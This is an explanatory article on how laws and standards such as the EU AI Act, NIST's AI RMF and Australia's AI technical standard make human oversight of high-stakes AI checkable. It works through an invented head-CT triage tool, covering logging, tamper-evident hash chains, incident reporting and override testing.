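# Operational frameworks for auditing and human control of high-stakes AI systems

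## What makes a framework for AI operational?

An operational framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of requirements specific enough for a checker to gather evidence and judge whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets each one. Laws, technical standards, audit procedures, certificates and company commitments can all take this form. Many grew out of shorter documents about values. In 2019, for example, a European Commission expert group published seven principles for trustworthy AI, including transparency, accountability, and human agency and oversight. Such principles are easy to endorse and almost impossible to fail, because they don't specify what an organisation has to do or who checks that it has done it.

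The frameworks matter most for high-stakes AI systems, meaning those whose failure can seriously harm people's health, safety, rights or livelihood, or damage critical services. Examples include software that screens job applicants and software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Duties usually fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

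"High-stakes" describes the damage a system could do, while "high-risk" is a legal category in the European Union's AI Act. Article 6 and Annex III of the Act set the category's boundaries, as *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) points out. A system can qualify as a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside assessment under EU product law. It can also qualify because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The brain-scan software is high-risk by the product route, because EU law treats it as a medical device. Software that selects targets for missiles is high-stakes but not high-risk, because the Act exempts systems with an exclusively military purpose.

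### From a principle to a verdict

Emergency departments use computed tomography (CT) scans of the head to find bleeding inside the skull, which can kill within hours. Several companies sell tools that examine each scan as it leaves the scanner and flag the ones that probably show a bleed. A flagged scan moves to the top of the radiologist's worklist, and the radiologist still makes the diagnosis. A false alarm makes other patients wait longer. If the tool misses a bleed, the urgent scan waits its turn, and a radiologist who has come to trust the tool may read it less carefully. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

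Suppose a hospital wants to follow the principle that humans should stay in control of this tool. Human control is the actual power of designated people to understand, override and stop an AI system, so the hospital first breaks the principle into at least one requirement for each of those powers. Each requirement then needs a control measure, which is a technical or organisational safeguard that meets it, and evidence that the safeguard works. A checker compares the evidence with a pass condition and gives a verdict. The hospital and its figures below are invented for illustration.

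| Requirement | Control measure | Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist on duty recognises when the tool is wrong | Training on scans that the tool misread | A reading test with 40 scans on which the tool missed a bleed | Radiologists find at least 36 of the 40 bleeds |
| The radiologist can move any scan up or down the worklist, whatever its flag | A manual override in the worklist software | Log entries showing who moved which scan, and when | 60 trial changes out of 60 take effect |
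| The radiologist can switch the tool off without halting the service | An off switch that returns the worklist to order of arrival | The record of an unannounced drill on a night shift | Flags stop within a minute and no scan disappears |

Someone had to choose every number in the last column, because the principle doesn't specify them. The tests also provide limited evidence because their samples are small. Finding 36 bleeds out of 40 is a success rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. A hospital that wanted to rule out a true rate below 80% would need a larger test. Similarly, an override that failed one time in twenty would still have a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or nearly 5%, of succeeding in all sixty trials.

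Buscemi and colleagues did this kind of translation for the AI Act's high-risk rules as a whole. They sorted the Act's obligations into eleven high-level requirements, split each into smaller ones, and attached activities that an assessor could carry out. Each activity either checks process, such as whether a document or a safeguard exists, or tests how the system behaves. Each targets the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product. For human oversight, which in EU law means monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed, an assessor confirms, among other things, that an operator can take over at any time and that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions. The researchers offer their breakdown as one traceable reading of the law and expect other sectors to need different ones.

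### Six tests of an operational framework

A framework can produce a verdict like the hospital's only if it settles six matters. First, it must define the object being assessed, such as version 4.2 of the head-CT tool running on one hospital's scanners, because "our AI" is too vague to pass or fail. The version matters because an update may change which bleeds the tool misses. The framework must also name the party responsible for each duty. The software company cannot train the hospital's radiologists, and the hospital cannot retrain the company's model, so a duty addressed to "stakeholders" is one that probably neither will carry out.

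The pass condition defines what result is good enough. The framework must specify the required evidence separately, because a hospital that may choose its own proof will tend to choose what it already has, typically a policy document. It must also specify who checks and what happens after a failure, such as a fine, a ban on sale, a lost contract or a public report. If failure has no consequence, the other five elements still produce a verdict, but the organisation can ignore it.

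### NIST's framework, which sets no pass mark

The best-known American framework, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), deliberately settles few of these matters. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, wrote it on instructions from Congress. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector.

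NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) organises work under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and training, "map" covers studying a system's purpose, setting and possible harms, "measure" covers testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" covers responding to them. Each function splits into categories and subcategories that describe outcomes. Two subcategories deal directly with human oversight. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define who does what when people and AI systems work together, and Map 3.5 calls for oversight processes that the organisation has defined, assessed and documented. NIST adds that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that organisations may select the categories that suit them.

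Measure 2.6 is the closest thing to a pass condition. It calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear. But Map 1.5 leaves the organisation to determine that tolerance, and NIST wrote that the framework "does not prescribe" one. One hospital could accept a head-CT tool and another could reject it at the same miss rate, and both would have followed the framework.

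NIST has some good reasons for not setting risk thresholds. Acceptable risk depends heavily on the use, and a threshold that suits a brain scan makes no sense for a warehouse robot. The agency expected existing rules in each sector to supply the limits, and asked organisations to define a reasonable tolerance where no such rules exist. It also conceded that where people cannot yet agree on what risk to tolerate, a risk management framework may not be readily applicable. The document gives organisations a shared vocabulary and a sensible division of labour, but auditors need to get their pass/fail criteria from elsewhere.

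Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is still the latest final version. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. Its diagram shows the same four functions, but "super intelligence" (SI) replaces "artificial intelligence" in the title.

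### Australia's list of 148 criteria

Australia's federal government went further towards a list that a checker can work through. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets digital policy for the federal public service, wrote the *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) for government agencies that buy, build or use AI. The standard has 42 statements of what an agency has to do, from a system's design to its shutdown. These statements contain 148 criteria, of which 90 are required and 58 recommended. An agency that skips a required criterion does not meet the standard.

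An agency that adopts the standard is responsible for meeting it, even when a contractor supplied the system, according to the Digital Transformation Agency. To support human control, agencies must define oversight mechanisms (Criterion 36), make the system auditable from end to end (Criterion 9) and monitor how people and the system work together once it is running (Criterion 134). Reducing staff over-reliance on the system, the automation bias that worries radiologists, is only a recommendation (Criterion 8).

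The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27* requires agencies to "perform controllability testing to verify human oversight and control". It gives no further detail on this test. For logging, by contrast, it specifies that the tester verifies that the system records warnings, errors and relevant changes, with the time, the system version and the person who made the change. If a federal agency ran the head-CT tool in its clinics, a checker could establish whether the agency had tested the override. But the agency would decide, when writing its own test criteria, whether 60 successes out of 60 were enough or 50 would do.

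The choice of safeguards is similarly open. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 11* mentions warnings to operators, transfer of control, manual override and safe disengagement, which is close to what the imaginary hospital installed. However, these appear in explanatory notes, which are not mandatory unless the agency specifies otherwise. The Australian standard therefore sets requirements for the organisation's conduct but mostly lets the organisation decide how well the system must perform. It still goes well beyond NIST's framework, because an agency that never tested its override has clearly failed to meet the standard.

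The consequence is the weakest part of the technical standard. The federal AI policy, as updated in December 2025, only "strongly recommends" adopting the standard, according to ACS (2025), Australia's professional body for computing. By contrast, the policy requires agencies to assess the impact of every AI use within its scope, and uses in the top risk tier need a designated board or senior executive and a yearly review. The standard's main text remains at Version 1, but in June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) added an addendum on agentic systems, which pursue goals with minimal human supervision. The addendum's first criterion, in the DTA's *Whole of AI lifecycle* statements, requires agencies to assign human accountability for these systems' decisions.

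### Who checks, and what a safety case is

An audit is a systematic check against stated criteria that ends in a reasoned conclusion. The company that makes the head-CT tool can check it in-house, and the hospital can check the company as a condition of buying. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both does the work. Under the AI Act, depending on the system, the provider either follows an internal procedure or brings in a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has authorised. Australia's standard likewise allows reviewers from inside or outside the agency.

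*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) describes a trade-off between having a system checked by people inside the company, who have a conflict of interest, and by outsiders, who may not get the data they need. In the paper, "third party" means anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. An employee from another department of the software company could meet this loose definition, so a hospital can learn little from the phrase alone about who did the checking.

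Whoever applies it, a criteria list can cover only the dangers people thought of when writing it. A safety case instead requires the organisation that wants to run a system to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators demanded safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

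In a safety case for the head-CT tool, the top claim might be that the tool is safe enough to order the worklist at this hospital overnight. Narrower claims would support it: a radiologist reads every scan within an hour however the tool flags it, the tool's miss rate on this hospital's scanners stays below a stated figure, and radiologists catch most of the misses. Each claim comes with evidence, and the hospital writes down its assumptions, for instance that nobody replaces the scanners. A reviewer then looks for weak points in the argument, such as test scans that came from different machines or a reading test that only the day staff took. A safety case can cover a danger that no list contains, but whether it passes depends on the reviewer's judgement, so two competent reviewers may disagree.

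### The box-ticking objection

Critics of checkable requirements argue that organisations learn to satisfy the check and lose sight of the danger. One example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The exercise had become paperwork because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of flying behind it was safe anyway.

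NIST gave a milder form of the same warning in its 2023 framework, noting that organisations can oversimplify or game measurements of risk. The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues shows where AI frameworks may be most exposed to this problem. Five of the seven activities they list for technical robustness test behaviour, for example through stress tests and simulated attacks, whereas all seven for human agency and oversight check process. An assessor could confirm that the override exists, the logs are running and somebody has written down the oversight arrangements without learning whether a radiologist notices a bleed that the system missed.

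Defenders of specific requirements reply that nobody can enforce vague ones. A regulator who wants to penalise a hospital has to identify an obligation the hospital failed to meet, and "keep humans in control" is too vague for that. Kim and colleagues reviewed existing methods for evaluating AI and found that many were too abstract to put into practice and lacked concrete standards for judging a system. They built a more concrete method, with set interview questions and a scoring rubric, and tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool that allocates housing assistance at a public agency. The method revealed problems specific to each system, and the six experts they interviewed mostly reviewed it favourably. This is early evidence that checkers can work with specific criteria, but it doesn't show whether the systems became safer afterwards.

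The reply is stronger than it first appears, because vague requirements can also be met by box-ticking. A hospital can define, assess and document its oversight process under Map 3.5 in a few pages that nobody on the night shift has read. The objection applies mainly to requirements that specify paperwork but not performance. In the imaginary hospital's table, an administrator could produce the log entries for the override even if no radiologist had ever needed it. The reading test is harder to fake because someone has to find the bleeds in the 40 scans.

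## What must a high-stakes AI system record, disclose and protect?

The log entries in the imaginary hospital's table count as proof only if the head-CT tool records the right events and nobody can change the records unnoticed. The EU's AI Act sets rules on both matters for high-risk systems. Articles 11 to 13 cover documentation, logging and information for deployers. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, Article 19 sets how long providers keep logs, and Article 73 covers incident reports. For most of the Act's duties, a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an annotated copy of the law.

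Most of these duties don't bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed all of them except incident reporting because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The postponed duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as the head-CT tool. If a company sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, later units of the same design generally stay exempt until the design changes significantly. The Commission may also limit the duties for some products where product law already protects people equally well.

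### What the provider writes down before the sale

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the system's design, training data, test results and a plan for monitoring it after sale. For the head-CT tool, one file can serve both the AI Act and EU medical-device law. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form, and in July 2026 the European Union extended this option to slightly larger companies.

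Deployers receive a separate document, the instructions for use. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces Article 13's amended list of what these instructions must contain. The hospital would learn the tool's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances known to reduce that accuracy, the built-in human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. But four of the seven items on performance and limitations, including performance for specific groups of people, apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". A provider that decides it isn't appropriate to include figures for patients over 80 can leave them out, and the hospital may never find out whether anyone measured them.

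Article 15 of the Act requires a head-CT tool to have only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is as vague as anything in NIST's framework. But Article 9 requires the provider to test the tool against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, and Article 15 requires it to declare the accuracy in the instructions. A checker can therefore check whether the provider set the threshold before the test, whether the tool met it, and whether the declared figure matches the test report. A provider could still set an easy target, but the hospital would see the declared accuracy and could buy a different tool.

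### What goes into a log entry

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs have to help people identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor its operation. The Act prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, so providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant. Logs for biometric identification must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

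AESIA's *Records guide* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, lists 19 kinds of information a log might contain. For an automated insulin-delivery system, the examples include the time and size of each dose, the patient's blood glucose before and after, and any alerts. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a shorter set: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. They also looked for a link to the system's version, which is needed to reproduce a result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, adds the changes that users make.

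An entry for the head-CT tool that combines these suggestions could look like this:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 2; 02:50:07 |
| System | Head-CT tool, version 4.2, settings file 17 |
| Input | Reference to scan 301, stored in the hospital archive |
| Output | No flag; score 0.31 against a threshold of 0.50 |
| Person and action | Radiologist R-07 moved the scan to the top of the worklist |
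| Reason given | Bleed visible on the left side |
| Result | Worklist confirmed the move at 02:50:08 |

An investigator could use this entry to retrieve the scan, rerun version 4.2 on it with the same settings, and check whether the score was 0.31. They could do none of this if the entry read only "02:50, priority changed".

European standards bodies are writing more detailed rules. The draft standard prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction has to be good enough for an authority or provider to verify that the system matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft also treats an expected change that fails to happen as an event, so if a scan goes in and no result comes out, the log should record the missing result. Providers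 have to examine the hazardous situations they have identified and match the level of traceability to them. Other clauses cover reassessing which events to log, protecting the logs and respecting privacy.

The draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard that describes common logging capabilities and a shared structure for the logged information. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a deliberate division of labour in which the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European standard connects it to the AI Act. By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The European standard is planned for publication in May 2027, and it would bring a presumption of compliance only after it is approved and cited in the EU's Official Journal.

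Logs for AI agents, which call other software and pass tasks to one another, need at least one more field. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, point out that a log can show every call an agent made without showing which authority permitted it. If an agent in the hospital asked a second agent to reorder the worklist, the entry would need to identify the person who granted that authority and the limits on it. Sharma and Shah propose an architecture but report no test results showing how well it works.

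### Why a log is not yet an audit record

An audit record is a log entry or document that an organisation keeps under rules on content, integrity, access and retention, so that it can serve as evidence. The AESIA guide lists similar requirements, including proof that the system itself wrote the entry and that no unauthorised person has changed it. By contrast, software engineers keep ordinary logs mainly to find faults. They can often edit or delete entries, and many systems overwrite the oldest ones when the disk is full.

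The Act requires providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the head-CT tool runs on the hospital's servers, the hospital probably has to keep the logs, and if it runs in the provider's cloud, the provider probably does. A sensible contract specifies who keeps them, because otherwise each party may assume that the other has them.

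Six months is a short time for a hospital to keep entries, because a patient may sue a year after a missed bleed, when both organisations could have lawfully deleted the relevant ones. Article 18 requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years, so an investigator could have detailed records of how the tool was supposed to behave but none of what it did that night. The CEN draft would help because, where a hazardous situation can cause irreversible harm, it requires entries to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

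Retention is also one of the easiest duties to check. Driouich and colleagues built software that finds gaps in compliance questionnaires and tested it on 41 answers about nine AI systems. It made no errors on retention, where it only had to compare a stated period with six months. Its overall score for identifying types of gap was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The sample is small, though. The software also checks only what organisations write about their logs, not the logs themselves, so an auditor should still test whether the organisation can produce an entry from five months ago.

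### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. It relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that works like a fingerprint. The same input always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the input gives a different one. The log then grows as follows:

1. The log begins with an agreed starting value, h₀.
2. When the first event, e₁, occurs, the system joins it to h₀ and stores the hash of the two: h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".
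3. For each later event, the system does the same with the previous hash: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ).
4. An auditor starts again from h₀, recomputes every hash and compares it with the stored one.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to compute by hand. A toy function can show the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the time of the event read as a number, and keeps the last three digits. With a starting value of 100, three events from the night shift give the following log.

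| Entry | Event | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14, tool reads scan 301 and raises no flag | 31 × 100 + 214 = 3,314 | 314 |
| 2 | 02:50, radiologist moves scan 301 to the top | 31 × 314 + 250 = 9,984 | 984 |
| 3 | 03:05, radiologist reports a bleed | 31 × 984 + 305 = 30,809 | 809 |

Suppose someone changes the time in entry 2 to 02:20 to hide the fact that the scan waited 36 minutes. The auditor recomputes 31 × 314 + 220 = 9,954 and gets 954, but the stored hash is 984. If the editor replaces the stored hash with 954 as well, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where 31 × 954 + 305 = 29,879 gives 879 instead of 809. To hide the change, the editor would have to recalculate every later hash in the log. Even then, anyone outside the hospital who had kept a copy of the last hash, 809, would see that the log now ends in 879.

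The toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so different logs will often share a hash. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷, and it hashes the whole entry instead of just the time.

A valid hash chain does not prove that a log is complete or accurate. The system may have failed to log some events or recorded false entries. Someone can also delete the most recent entries without invalidating the rest. If the last of three entries is deleted, the first two still pass every check. Without an outside copy of a hash, someone with full access can even rewrite the entire log and produce a valid chain.

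To reveal whether entries have been cut from the end of the log or rewritten, the hospital can send the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside body at regular intervals. If it does this every hour, any change to entries from before the last deposit will create a mismatch, but entries from the past hour remain exposed. An auditor needs a second source to find events that never reached the log. For example, if the scanner counted 212 head scans and the log contains 209, someone has to explain the three missing entries.

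The log is simple to test. The tester changes one entry in a copy of the log, then removes the last few entries, and confirms that the checking software raises an alarm both times. The tester then sends 100 known trial scans through the tool and counts the entries. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or any other specific technique, so a provider could meet its wording with a log that an administrator can edit.

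### When something goes wrong

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has to report the incident to the authority of the member state where it happened as soon as the provider establishes a link between the incident and the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows at most 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement, meaning an unlawful act that harms people across several member states.

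A first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. An immediate fix may erase the only copy of the version that failed. If a deployer cannot reach the provider within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

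For medical devices such as the head-CT tool, Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If the tool missed a bleed and the patient died, the company would report the death under medical-device law, and the AI Act's ten-day deadline would not apply. If the tool missed more bleeds in one ethnic group and thereby broke discrimination law, the company would have to report under the AI Act. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance proposes a similar split for critical infrastructure. Companies avoid reporting the same event twice, but the evidence about AI failures ends up in several places.

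*Article 73*, a page in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online guide to the Act, gives 2 August 2026 as the date this duty took effect. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so probably no provider has to file a report before then.

### What needs protecting, and how to test it

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. Systems that keep learning after sale also have to limit feedback loops. For example, if the company retrained the head-CT tool on reports from radiologists who had come to trust it, the tool's mistakes would return as training data. A tester can check robustness with blurred scans, scans from other machines and a simulated server failure.

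Article 15's cybersecurity requirements cover attempts by outsiders to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. They mention manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, a high-risk system that meets that law's conditions also counts as meeting these requirements. The Digital Omnibus restated this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. The rule doesn't apply to the head-CT tool, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

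Four assets in a high-stakes system deserve particular attention. The least familiar is the override channel, which carries a person's commands to override or stop the system.

| Asset | Why it matters | How to test its protection |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training | A thief can run the model without the provider's safeguards | Authorised testers try to reach the weights; reviewers compare the access list with staff who need access |
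| Training and patient data | Altered data can change the model's behaviour, and leaked data harms patients | Compare files with a trusted copy; check whether staff notice test records that someone has altered |
| Logs | Without them, nobody can reconstruct a failure | Alter and shorten a copy; compare entry counts with a second source |
| Override channel | Radiologists could lose the power to stop the tool, or an outsider could gain it | Send stop commands under heavy load and during a network fault; confirm that the system rejects unauthorised ones |

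Security reviews often depend heavily on who performs them. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) presents a method meant to reduce this dependence. An assessor inspects specified evidence, such as a build log or a list of software components, and scores each security measure from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then convert the scores into a rating of how feasible each known type of attack is. The researchers applied the method to five open-source AI projects and raised selected scores to the maximum. The overall risk index fell from 198 to 184 for one project and from 324 to 266 for another, but the worst-case rating stayed the same because other protections were still missing. The improvements were mostly hypothetical, so the experiment shows how the scoring behaves but provides little evidence about whether real attackers would fail. It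 suggests that a buyer should ask for the worst rating as well as the total.

### RAND's five levels and NIST's overlays

Article 15 does not specify how strong an attacker the system must withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposes five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop. It also identifies 38 ways someone could steal the weights.

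| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The attackers range from one person with a budget of up to $1,000 to around 1,000 people with up to $1 billion. The RAND team considered SL5 unachievable in 2024 and thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The proposed measures include keeping fewer copies of the weights, restricting access to them, and hiring outside teams to try to steal them.

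The scale has since become a common vocabulary, though RAND has no power to enforce it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels in 2025 to state its security targets. Drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI set SL3 as a goal, but under the final version of July 2025, companies instead specify which attackers they intend to stop. Testing gets harder towards the top of the scale. A hired team can imitate a criminal group fairly well, and it can imitate an insider if the company gives it an employee's access. Nobody can hire the equivalent of a large state operation, so a claim to have reached SL5 would have to rest mostly on argument and design review.

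NIST is taking a more conventional approach by adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to AI. The catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, contains more than 1,000 security and privacy measures, and US federal agencies have to use it. An overlay selects the measures that matter for one situation and adapts them. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers, and by early 2026 the work had reached discussion drafts. The advantage is that the catalogue comes with assessment procedures, in which an assessor examines documents, interviews staff and tests the safeguard. Security teams can use the draft overlays as guidance, but auditors can't fail anyone for not meeting them until the text is final.

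### Disclosure against confidentiality

A provider that published everything about its system would reveal its design to competitors and its weak points to attackers. It would also expose personal data in the logs, such as patients' health data in a log of brain scans. But an auditor can't check a system that the provider keeps entirely secret. The AI Act handles this conflict mainly by giving different people different information. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how, for general-purpose models, the most sensitive information goes to the narrowest audience, under a duty of confidentiality, while the public gets a summary. For high-risk systems, authorities and notified bodies see the technical documentation, and deployers see the instructions. Separate transparency laws require frontier AI companies to publish some information.

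Source code is the most closely guarded item. The European Commission's *Article 74* lets authorities see it only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system complies, and have exhausted other tests and documents or found them insufficient. Article 78 requires authorities and notified bodies to protect any trade secrets they obtain. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, this protection is meant to support trustful cooperation between authorities. It probably also makes companies less reluctant to share information.

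Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that companies can obstruct the duties in Articles 13 to 15 by claiming that a system's basic functions are proprietary. The hospital needs to know that the head-CT tool performs badly on blurred scans, and that fact hardly seems to deserve protection as a trade secret. The exact training method has a stronger case for protection, since the hospital can use the tool safely without knowing it.

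In July 2026 the European Union strengthened its requirements for companies to share information about AI systems. If a business turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. It can now be fined if it doesn't. However, the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and cautious providers may well include that term in every contract.

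Some techniques reduce the conflict. The hospital can deposit the latest hash of its log with an outside body, which commits it to the log's contents without revealing them. If entries are easy to guess, the hospital needs to add a random number to each one before hashing, or an outsider could try likely entries until one matched. The log can also refer to scan 301 without containing the image or the patient's name, so the hospital can delete the personal data when the law requires it and leave the chain intact.

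Patients get the least information. The Act lets people complain to an authority about any suspected breach, but it gives them a right to an explanation of an individual decision only for systems listed in Annex III, as Eduverse notes. The head-CT tool is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is listed in Annex III, so a patient whose bleed the tool missed would have to rely on other laws to see the log entry.

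## How do frameworks specify human control?

In the imaginary hospital's log, radiologist R-07 moved scan 301 to the top of the worklist after the head-CT tool missed the bleed. She could do this because she recognised the error, the software accepted her change and the hospital had given her the right to overrule the tool. A framework for human control has to make such corrections likely on every shift, even when the radiologist is tired and the tool has been right for months.

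The AI Act divides responsibility for human control between providers and deployers. Article 14 sets out what the provider's system must allow people to do, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to oversee it. Both articles apply from December 2027 at the earliest, like most of the rules for high-risk systems.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The text, which Eduverse reproduces as amended in July 2026, lists five abilities that overseers need. A non-binding guide to human oversight from Spain's AESIA (2025) suggests measures for each ability. The last column of the table below adds a test that a checker could run on the head-CT tool.

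| What the overseer must be able to do | AESIA's measures | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Clear information about performance; an interface that suits both technical and medical staff | Ask radiologists which scans the tool reads badly, and compare their answers with the instructions for use |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training; a mode that produces deliberate errors | Count how many planted errors the radiologists catch |
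| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations in the reader's own language and level of detail, including what would have changed the result | Ask what a score of 0.31 means for the patient |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A person validates each proposal; the log keeps both the proposal and the person's final action | Make trial changes to the worklist |
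| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Immediate deactivation, plus a plan for continuing the service | Run an unannounced drill |

The requirement on automation bias is the weakest of the five. An overseer only has to be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, so a provider could argue that a warning on the login screen is enough. AESIA's forced-error mode is much more demanding. The provider builds a switch that makes the system produce wrong outputs. It works only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in live use could harm a patient. The deployer then uses the switch before launch and in training. In AESIA's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and enter the correct one.

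AESIA gives no pass mark for this exercise, so the deployer must choose one, as the imaginary hospital did when it set its at 36 bleeds out of 40. People who know they are being tested may also be more alert than on an ordinary night.

Article 14 requires providers to enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". This wording is sensible for a law that covers both hiring software and medical devices, but it lets a provider argue that almost any missing safeguard was not required. There is not yet a harmonised standard for human oversight that would settle such arguments.

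Sometimes the provider can't explain the system's limits because it doesn't know them. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 into guiding questions for hiring systems. They chose a hard case, in which the provider builds its system on another company's general-purpose model. If that company withholds technical details, the provider struggles to collect evidence, and the recruiter struggles to oversee a ranking that nobody can fully explain to them.

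Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is one of the article's few numerical requirements. However, EU or national law can waive it as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match probably does the most harm.

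### Competence, training and authority

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. For the head-CT tool, competence means the radiologist can read a head scan without help. Training covers the tool's weaknesses, such as its handling of blurred scans. Authority means she can overrule the tool or switch it off without first asking a manager.

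The deployer also has to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system runs. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

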